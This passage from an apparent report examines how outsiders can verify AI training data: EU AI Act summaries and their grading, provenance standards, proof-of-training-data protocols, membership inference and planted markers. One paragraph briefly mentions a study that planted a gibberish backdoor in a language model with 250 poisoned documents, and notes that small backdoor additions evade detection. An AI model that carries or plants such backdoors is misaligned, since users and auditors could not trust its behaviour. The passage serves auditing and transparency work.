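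The entry on crawled data also falls short, even though the Commission requires more detail there. OpenAI listed kinds of site, such as patent repositories and government resources, instead of the domain names the form requires. It gave the collection period as roughly March 2013 to May 2026. OpenAI was founded in December 2015 and doesn't explain in the summary who collected the earlier material.

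In July 2026, Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* compared 11 training-data summaries from nine developers. The table shows the answers on three data sources for seven of the models. It corrects Maynard's "yes" for OpenAI on licensing, because both the "yes" and "no" boxes are empty in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*.

| Developer and model | Licensed by rightsholders | Private data from others | Own crawler |
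|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Muse Spark | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Neither box ticked | Yes | Yes |
| SpeakLeash, Bielik v3 11B | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bria AI, Bria 3.2 | Yes | No | No |
| Hugging Face, SmolLM3-3B | No | No | No |
| Swiss AI, Apertus-70B | No | No | No |

These answers distinguish developers that buy data from those that don't, but they can't show how many licences Meta has. Google answered only three of the six questions about sources, and Microsoft answered some yes-or-no questions with prose. Maynard points out that developers report all this information themselves and nobody has audited it.

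The size bands are even less informative, because six of the 11 models are in the top band, including the small open model SmolLM3-3B as well as GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5. Bria was the only developer to volunteer precise figures, of up to 19.2 billion tokens and 479 million images.

### How the AI Accountability Lab grades the summaries

The most systematic reviews come from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the method. Two of the lab's researchers wrote it with a colleague at Mozilla, which funded the work. The method divides the form into 242 checks. A reviewer scores each check as 0, 0.5 or 1 and multiplies the score by a weight for importance. For example, providing the required list of domains has a weight of 25, while giving the date of the last update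 has a weight of 1.

The weighted scores produce two grades. The transparency grade combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and the usefulness grade combines how easily people can get the information and how easily they can understand it. A second reviewer then goes through the scores with the first. They recorded no disagreements over the first five summaries, but this is weak evidence that the scoring is reliable because the second reviewer didn't score the summaries independently.

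The method follows the Commission's form, so it shares the form's bias towards covering scraped data in more detail than licensed data. Four of the 242 checks concern data licensed by rightsholders, compared with 46 for scraped data. A developer can get full marks for private data without naming any of its suppliers. Bria, which trained its model entirely on licensed data, scored 100% in that category because it had so little to disclose.

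The reviewers also can't see the training corpus. AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026) gave OpenAI's entry on private data 100% for correctness, but that score can't reflect a comparison with the data itself. The same entry scored 35% for transparency and 100% for usefulness. Usefulness depended only on whether a non-expert could understand the description, so even a vague description could score highly.

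#### The missing lists of domains

None of the first five summaries, which the team had found by January 2026, came from the leading developers. Apertus scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored lowest, with 33% and 25%, although the reviewers weren't sure Microsoft had meant the document as an AI Act summary. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) argue that if small teams can complete the form well, rich companies can too. Small open projects do have an easier job in one respect, since Apertus and SmolLM3 had no licensed data, private data or crawlers of their own to describe.

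The number of summaries had grown to 39 by August, when enforcement began. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no developer had listed the specific websites it crawled. Some hadn't run crawlers, so the rule didn't apply to them. Others had run them but gave only general descriptions. The stricter rule for scraped data had therefore not yet produced more disclosure than the weak one for licensed data. An outsider still couldn't tell from the summaries whether a developer had scraped or bought a particular site's data.

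Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025, alleging that the company had scraped Reddit users' comments to train Claude. The Lab found no information about scraped domains in Anthropic's summary. A list of domains could have shown whether Reddit was among the largest sources.

Most developers also named Common Crawl without giving the version. Common Crawl releases dated collections that anyone can search, so with the version, the plumber could check whether that collection contained the forum. The developer might have filtered the page out before training, but the plumber would still learn far more from the version than from a "yes" on licensing. In *Claude Opus 5*, AI Accountability Lab notes that Anthropic named no dataset other than Common Crawl for that model.

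Some wording left it unclear what a developer had done. Microsoft, for example, wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content. The summaries were also hard to find, and OpenAI linked to its own from a general help page about the AI Act. Google used one summary for whole families of models that it may have trained differently.

#### The count in December

The AI Accountability Lab had found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them by early December 2026, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency*. The table groups the grades by letter, ignoring pluses.

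| Grade | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 7 |
| B | 9 | 4 |
| C | 46 | 26 |
| D | 3 | 26 |
| F | 0 | 1 |

One summary from the French developer Pleias received an A+ for both transparency and usefulness. All the graded summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic received a C or C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. In August the Lab had found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, but ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek have since published theirs.

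The Lab also lists 46 models that it thinks should have a summary but found none for. This judgement is preliminary, and it doesn't mean that 46 developers are breaking the law, because one summary can cover several models and an update to an old model may not need a new one. Open Future warned in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that developers might present new models as updates to delay disclosure. OpenAI already states that its summary for GPT-6 Astra applies to all later releases in the model's lifecycle, which will make it harder for outsiders to tell whether a later version used newly bought data. The Commission requires developers to update a summary every six months if further training has made it out of date, or sooner if the change is significant.

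### California's law and the Stanford index

California has a similar law, AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners and whether the developer purchased or licensed the data. As written, the law goes further than the EU form because the summary includes the owner of a licensed archive.

PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave broad descriptions in their first filings and left out details of individual datasets. The law requires a "high-level summary", which let them omit those details. xAI sued in December 2025 to block the law, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets. By July 2026, xAI had nevertheless published an EU summary in which it answered "yes"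 for all six kinds of data source. The EU form let it acknowledge licensed data without naming the sellers.

Voluntary disclosures contain similar information. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, Stanford researchers score developers on how much they reveal about their models. The 2025 edition found that training data was one of the subjects companies were most secretive about. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, prepared for the index, takes its description of how Anthropic acquires data from the company's own documentation for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The description mentions public web pages, private data from third parties, labelling services and paid contractors, users who opted in, and data that Anthropic generated itself.

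The report confirms that Anthropic paid people to produce some of its data, but it doesn't identify the labelling companies. A researcher who discovered fraud at one of them couldn't use the report to work out whether Anthropic had bought the affected data.

### What regulators, courts and licensors can inspect

Regulators can ask developers for more than a short public summary. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers, test their models and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*. A developer that fails to publish a proper summary can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

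The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. The Commission chose companies that had published no summary or hadn't answered informal questions about copyright. A company that ignores a formal request can receive a second one, and can be fined if it still doesn't answer.

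According to the Commission's notice, however, the AI Office will review whether a summary is complete but won't check whether a developer used a particular work. The Office could therefore object that OpenAI listed kinds of site instead of domains. It wouldn't investigate whether the plumber's answer was in the corpus, even if the plumber used the complaint tool it has since launched.

| Who is looking | What they can see | Main limit |
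|---|---|---|
| The public | The published summary | It doesn't identify individual works |
| The AI Office | Documents it demands and models it tests | It doesn't check for particular works |
| A party to a lawsuit | Evidence the other side must hand over | Lawsuits are expensive, and some evidence stays sealed |
| A seller with an audit right | Records covered by its contract | It can't see data from other sellers |

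Payment helps only the seller in the last row, and only if its contract includes an audit right. Lawsuits can produce much more detail, as the one against Anthropic did, but that case concerned books the company had taken without paying.

Confidential inspection could make up for some of the secrecy around licensed data. The AI Office could ask a developer for a private list of its licences and compare it with the published summary. It could find out, for instance, what OpenAI meant by answering "Other", without making the prices or the sellers' names public. The Office would still learn only about the contracts, and an aggregator that sold its users' work does not have to publish a training summary unless it also develops models.

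Preparing a summary may also lead developers to keep better internal records. Blankvoort and colleagues note that a developer can't fill in the form well without accurate, up-to-date information about its datasets. For models released before August 2025, the Commission allows a developer to leave out information it can't recover, but the developer must identify the gap in its summary and explain it.

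## Provenance standards and technical tests of what a model was trained on

Several groups have proposed standard formats for the records that a developer needs to fill in the EU form, and researchers have looked for ways to infer a model's training data from the model itself. These efforts address three separate questions: who says where the data came from, whether the file has changed since, and whether a developer trained a particular model on it. Only changes to the file can be checked easily and reliably.

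### What hashes and signatures can show

Suppose a home-repair forum sells an archive of one million posts to a model developer. Before delivery, the forum computes a hash, or fingerprint, of the file so that the developer can detect later changes. But anyone who can replace the file can often replace a hash stored beside it, so the forum also adds a digital signature. The signature uses two linked numbers called keys, one that the forum keeps secret and one that it publishes. The forum signs the hash with the secret key, and anyone can use the public key to confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that hash.

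The developer then knows that it has the file the forum signed. Like any attestation, the signature doesn't show whether a plumber or a chatbot wrote the posts. Mano and colleagues separate four things a buyer may want to verify: the parties, the data, the permitted uses and the history of handling. Evidence about one can't replace evidence about another. An untouched file may come from a seller with no right to sell it, and an accurate copy of measurements is of little use if nobody calibrated the instrument.

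Storing the hash on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers share and nobody can easily rewrite, doesn't solve this. Allen and colleagues point out that if someone wrongly registers a chatbot's answer as human writing, the ledger will preserve the mistake permanently.

A dated hash shows that a file existed by a certain day. That could help a payment scheme that credits original data before copies, or a registry that refuses works published after a developer assembled its corpus. But someone who copied the plumber's answer and registered it first would have the earlier date.

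Legitimate cleaning also changes the hash, because removing duplicates, deleting usernames and filtering out spam each produce a new file. To link the forum's archive to the final corpus, the developer has to record the hash before and after every step, along with the code it ran.

### What the standards record

The Data and Trust Alliance, a consortium of large companies, publishes provenance standards for datasets that change hands. The fields cover who issued the dataset, where it came from if the issuer isn't the source, when and how it was produced, which licence applies and where to find the consent documents. A developer that wanted to trace the plumber's answer would need most of this information, but the issuer fills in the fields and the format includes no test of whether the entries are accurate.

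The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) has a standard for individual files such as photographs. A camera, editing program or image generator attaches content credentials, which are signed information about the file's origin, author and edits. If someone changes the picture without updating the credentials, the two no longer match. But the credentials are easy to remove, and a camera that photographs a fake image on a screen will attach valid credentials to the photograph.

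A software bill of materials lists the components in a program so that companies can check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. Two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can also describe AI models and datasets. RAND's *Data Provenance* lists CycloneDX's machine-learning version among provenance tools. If a forum announced that an attacker had poisoned its archive, a developer with complete lists could quickly find every model that used the archive.

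A site's owner might use RSL, the Internet Licensing Collective's format for licence terms, to let search engines index its pages but charge for training on them. A crawler's operator can sign each page request so that the website can tell the real crawler from an impostor using its name.

Pay-per-crawl lets websites charge crawlers for access to pages. In the version introduced by the network company Cloudflare in July 2025, the website responds to an unpaid request with a price, the crawler's operator can pay or go without the page, and Cloudflare handles the billing. The resulting log shows which crawler fetched which page, when and for how much.

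| Standard | Main fields | What someone else can verify | What depends on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and Trust Alliance | Issuer, source, dates, method, licence, consent | Very little without the supporting documents | Nearly every field |
| C2PA content credentials | Origin, author, edits | Who signed, and whether the file has changed | Whether the content is genuine |
| Dataset entry in a bill of materials | Name, owner, description, hash | Whether a copy matches the hash | Whether the list is complete |
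| RSL | Permitted uses, price | What terms the site published | Whether the site owns the text |
| Signed requests and pay-per-crawl logs | Crawler, page, time, price | Which operator asked for the page | What the developer did with the page |

The available adoption figures are mostly counts of supporters. The collective behind RSL has more than 3,000 backers, but a site can publish terms that no developer has agreed to follow. Counts of training datasets that carry the Alliance's fields or content credentials are hard to find. In the study of licence chains, only 7.1% of Hugging Face models declared their training data at all, which suggests that few developers would fill in a long form voluntarily.

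### Whether payment rewards true entries

Payment gives sellers a reason to fill in the fields that buyers care about, but not necessarily to do so truthfully. Suppose a broker can charge $20,000 more for an archive with complete consent records, but would owe $100,000 in compensation if the buyer discovered that the records were invented. Inventing them is profitable on average if the chance of discovery is below 20%. The chance could easily be lower than that, because a buyer can check consent records only by contacting the authors.

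Mano and colleagues found in their simulation that honest sellers join a certification scheme whenever the price premium exceeds the fee. The same premium would attract dishonest sellers if the certifier didn't inspect anything.

Falsifying a record is riskier when the false entry costs someone else money and that person can see it. Pay-per-crawl logs have this advantage because a missing visit costs the website money, an added visit costs the crawler's operator money, and each can keep its own record. However, even an accurate log doesn't show whether the pages sold were worth anything.

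Licence fields have weaker protection against false entries. An author who didn't agree to the sale would lose from a record stating that every author had, but probably never sees it. The seller and the developer both benefit when the record says everyone agreed, at least until someone sues.

### Following one archive from forum to developer

Suppose the forum sells its million posts to a broker, which adds 300,000 posts from elsewhere and sells the combined file to a developer. Each party uses and signs a detailed provenance record.

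| Stage | Entry in the record | Possible falsehood | Would it pass unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user posts an answer | Account name and date | A chatbot wrote it | Yes, unless a moderator suspects it |
| The forum exports its archive | "Written by users, who consented under the terms of use" | Some users had copied their answers from other sites | Yes, unless someone searches for the originals |
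| The broker combines the files | "All posts licensed from forums" | The broker scraped the extra 300,000 | Yes, if the developer sees only the broker's record |
| The broker delivers the file | Hash and signature | Someone changed the file on the way | No, because the hash wouldn't match |
| The developer trains a model | "Used in this model", or no entry | The developer left the archive off its list | Yes, unless someone tests the model or inspects the training run |

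The technology reliably detects only changes made to the file in transit. The developer could also catch the broker's lie if the forum had hashed and signed each post separately, because the 300,000 scraped posts would have no signed hashes. This works only if the broker leaves the text of each post unchanged and passes on the forum's list of signed hashes, so the developer would need to require both in the contract.

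Hashes of training data need little storage. A common type of hash takes up 32 bytes, so hashes for all 17 billion posts and comments that Reddit held at the end of 2023 would fill about half a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. Jia and colleagues identify harder problems. Existing tools for tracking data require people to add information by hand, a record has to represent mixtures of work from potentially millions of creators, and developers may not want to reveal how they filter and combine data.

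### Checking a whole training run

The last row of the table needs a different kind of evidence, because even a perfect record of a dataset doesn't show what a developer did with it. An inspector could retrain the model on the declared data and compare the results, but a government that did this for every developer would need as much computing power as all of them combined.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a cheaper protocol, which they call proof of training data. It works as follows:

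1. The developer hashes every item in the dataset and uses the hashes to generate the model's random starting values and the order of the data. Changing one item would change the whole order, which makes it very hard to invent a false dataset afterwards that fits the finished model.
2. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model.
3. The inspector receives the data, the code and the checkpoints. A model is unusually good at predicting text it has just seen, so the inspector tests whether each checkpoint does best on the data that supposedly came just before it.
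4. If a stretch of training looks suspicious, the inspector repeats it and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

The main experiments used GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens. Testing 1% of the data in each stretch of training took about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any repeated stretches. The tests exposed checkpoints that came from two different runs, checkpoints that were not produced by training, and data that the developer claimed to have used but had skipped.

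Undeclared data is harder to find because the inspector can't test a model on text they don't have. Choi and colleagues added 5% extra computer code to one of the 18 stretches, and the model's parameters changed by a suspicious amount. The added code was about 25 million tokens, nearly 60 times as much text as the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used to plant their gibberish backdoor. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol can't yet detect copyright violations or backdoors that involve small additions. They describe the tests as heuristics and don't give a guaranteed error rate. The protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the data in advance.

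The inspector has to see almost everything a developer keeps secret. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a public data trust that would get this access by asking developers for their checkpoints, to verify that they had trained on the trust's data and nothing else. The trust could check them in secret or hire a third party legally bound to keep them confidential.

#### Proofs that keep the data secret

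Cryptography may reduce the need for disclosure. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a computation was correct without seeing its private inputs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a scheme in which a developer commits to a fixed dataset and a list of its sources, then proves that each update used data from that dataset. The scheme covers fine-tuning that adjusts a limited set of parameters. It would stop a developer from secretly swapping the data, but the proof would still be valid if a broker had lied about where the data came from.

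According to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, October 2026), proving the full training of a large model this way still takes too much computation to be practical. The paper proposes an alternative in which the developer commits to a finished model, an auditor chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. For the operations benchmarked, producing a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion. Checking a proof took less than half a second. The proof doesn't show what the developer trained the model on, but it could help an auditor who needs the model's scores for particular texts and doesn't trust the developer to report them.

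Allen and colleagues describe training models inside a hardware-protected computing environment that issues a certificate naming the data sources and the training software. On current hardware, this adds substantial overhead to large training runs.

### Looking for traces in a finished model

Outsiders rarely have checkpoints, so they look for traces of particular texts in the model, a method called membership inference. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) studied it as a threat to privacy, since it might reveal that a patient's record was in a hospital dataset. Copyright owners now hope to use it as evidence that a model was trained on their work.

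To test whether a language model was trained on a text, the tester usually looks at the probability the model assigns to each word. Training on a text makes its words slightly more probable. But some texts are easy to predict anyway, so the tester needs to know how probable the words would have been without that training.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. The Allen Institute for AI has released OLMo 2, a model with 1 billion parameters, along with its training data and the settings that fix the data's order. Banaei and colleagues repeated a late stage of its training, which used 50 billion tokens, and replaced 0.135% of the tokens with new documents. They had sorted these documents into 7,814 pairs of similar type, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one from each pair to include. They compared the resulting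 model with the institute's own, which was trained on the same data except for the replacements.

In the main group of 4,832 pairs, where the model saw each included document once, training made each token about 2.2% more probable on average. The included document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs. The effect was therefore clear on average but rarely strong enough to identify a single document. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unused documents, the test detected only 3.8% of the used ones. A refined score raised this to 8.8%.

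Even a 1% false-positive rate is too high for searching a large archive. If a publisher tested 100,000 articles and the developer had trained on 200 of them, the basic test would correctly flag about eight and wrongly flag about 998.

The results also depend on what the tester can compare the model with. The next table shows the share of individual documents that the basic score detected when the tester set a separate threshold for each kind of text, again with 1% false positives. The last column shows how many matched pairs the tester needs for an 80% chance of detecting that the developer used a collection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

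| Comparison model | Single documents caught | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| The published checkpoint from before this stage | 2.8% | 87 |
| A model trained on the institute's data in a different order | 8.2% | 14 |
| The institute's matching run | 16.5% | 13 |

With a single threshold for all texts and no comparison model, none of the methods detected more than 1.6% of the documents. An outsider testing a commercial chatbot is likely to face the same limits. Their position may be worse, because the tests also need the probability of each token, which some companies do not reveal.

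Forum posts were much easier to detect than long documents. With the best comparison model, the test caught 52% of posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, but only 5.5% of scientific papers. The plumber's answer may therefore leave clearer evidence than a long article. Repetition also made papers easier to detect. The test caught 6% of papers that appeared once, 14% of those that appeared twice, 41% of those that appeared four times and 79% of those that appeared eight times, although the repeated groups had only about 100 pairs each. After the institute's full training recipe for turning the model into a chatbot, 89% of the average effect remained.

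The small number of pairs needed for a collection is promising, but a 5% false-alarm risk is high for an accusation in court. With the best comparison model, by the same statistical approximation, about 45 pairs would give a 95% chance of detection and a false-alarm risk of one in 1,000.

#### Why critics reject it as proof

These tests worked because Banaei and colleagues knew exactly which documents they had left out. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove* that nobody can establish a test's false-positive rate on a commercial model. That would require retraining the model without the disputed text, and outsiders have neither the data nor the money.

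Substitute comparison texts can mislead. A newspaper might compare its old articles with ones it published after the developer stopped collecting data, but the newer ones discuss different events. Comparing a published article with an unpublished draft can mislead more subtly, because the model may have learned about the published version from other texts. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. A model trained on fan pages and reviews, but not on the novels, would still assign "Harry Potter" a far higher probability.

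The OLMo experiment supports this criticism. Adding many scientific papers to the training data also improved the model's predictions of papers it had never seen, and this improvement was larger than the extra gain from including a particular paper. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unseen papers with unseen Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly classified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. Using more papers in such a comparison wouldn't fix the error.

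Developers can also hide the evidence by training on reworded texts. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) had AI models reword a set of texts without changing their meaning, then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on the new versions. Nine membership tests that had picked up signals from the original wording became much less effective. The researchers conclude that such tests aren't sufficient evidence on their own. They also note that the court in the Anthropic case relied on documents and the company's admissions, not on analysis of the model.

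### Planted markers

A publisher can avoid the problem of the unknown error rate by adding a random string to a text before publishing it, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. Suppose the forum puts a random nine-digit number in the hidden code of a page. It later ranks all billion possible numbers by the probability a model assigns to each. If the model never saw the page, the real number is no more likely than any other to rank highly. With N possible strings, the chance that the real one lands in the top k by luck is at most k/N, so the chance that it lands in the top 1,000 is at most one in a million.

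The forum has to choose the number at random and keep people from repeating it elsewhere. It also has to prove that it didn't choose the number after seeing the results, which it could do by giving a third party a signed and dated record of the number before publication. A hash suits this purpose because it only has to show whether the record has changed. The forum must also report every test, because a publisher that tried 100 separate markers, each with a 1% chance of a false hit, would have a 63% chance of getting at least one.

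A test with a low error rate may still find nothing. The developer may strip hidden code from web pages or delete strings that look like rubbish, and a marker that appears only once may not leave a strong enough trace. Repeating the marker on many pages would strengthen the trace but also make the marker easier to filter out.

*Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes less conspicuous markers, including odd phrases and patterns in computer code. In 36,000 simulated trials, the method ranked a case where the developer had used the marked text above one where it hadn't 89% of the time, and more than 86% of the time when the text had been completely reworded. But the simulation's assumptions came from earlier studies of membership inference, and the method hasn't yet been tested on a real language model.

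Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of evidence. A publisher can use an AI model to write or reword text with a hidden statistical preference for certain words, then test the developer's model for that preference. However, text sold as human writing would then no longer be entirely human. A publisher can also show that the model reproduces a long, distinctive passage when given a short prompt. This requires only ordinary chatbot access, but models don't memorise most of their training data well enough to reproduce it.

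#### Reddit's test post

Reddit used a planted post as evidence in its October 2025 lawsuit against the AI search company Perplexity and three data-scraping services. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) compared the method to tracing a bank robber with marked bills. Only Google's search engine could crawl the post. Within hours, Perplexity's answers included the post's contents, according to PPC Land's *Reddit sues data scrapers and Perplexity over unauthorized content access*. Reddit argued that Perplexity or one of the scraping services must have taken the post from Google's search results.

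If Reddit's description is right, a coincidence is very unlikely, although one post doesn't provide a measured error rate. The test needed no access to Perplexity's systems, but it didn't show who had copied the post, which is why the complaint names Perplexity "and/or its Co-Defendants".

It also did not show that anyone had trained a model on Reddit's posts, since an answer engine can quote a page it has only just fetched. Perplexity replied on Reddit that it "doesn't train foundation models", according to Banner Witcoff's *Reddit Sues Perplexity Alleging Illegal Scraping of Google Excerpts* (2025). Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal* nevertheless describes the scraped content as meant for training. The judge largely declined to dismiss the case at the end of July 2026, and MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (2026)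 reported that both companies still faced Reddit's claims. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true.

### Royalties and contractual audits

None of these tests could divide a royalty pool fairly. A marker can at best show that the developer used a particular text, not how much it used. In the OLMo experiment, the average trace grew in proportion to the number of copies, but traces varied too much between documents to price any one of them. If a pool paid for detectable traces, members would also have a reason to repeat their posts and fill them with markers, which developers would then have to clean out of the data.

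A royalty system would therefore have to start from the developer's own log. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes a ledger that links hashes of the data, the training steps and the finished model to the calculated value of each contribution. An auditor could tell from the ledger whether anyone had altered it later, but not whether the developer had carried out the training or the valuation as stated. A royalty pool would still need inspections to catch entries that were false from the start.

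These tests are better suited to contractual audits, because a seller often needs only a yes or no. A news publisher might want to know whether a buyer that licensed articles for use in search answers also trained on them, or whether a former customer kept using an archive after its licence expired. It could also put different markers in each buyer's copy, so that it could tell whose copy had leaked if the markers turned up in another company's model.

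A contract can also provide the access and planning that membership inference usually lacks. Before delivering an unpublished archive, the seller could sort similar documents into pairs, withhold one from each pair at random and leave a sealed list with a third party. The developer would agree to provide scores for both sets from the finished model and from a suitable comparison model. This copies the design of the OLMo experiment, but a developer would be reluctant to train a second large model for comparison. If it used an earlier checkpoint instead, the seller would need more pairs. The method wouldn't work for the forum's public posts, because a crawler could have collected the ones the forum withheld.

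A negative result would not show that the developer hadn't used the archive, because the developer might have reworded it or the traces might be too faint to detect. Showing that would take something closer to the protocol of Choi and colleagues, with a full record of the training run. That record would include other sellers' data, which the developer has usually promised to keep confidential, so the contract would have to name an independent inspector whom all the sellers trusted.
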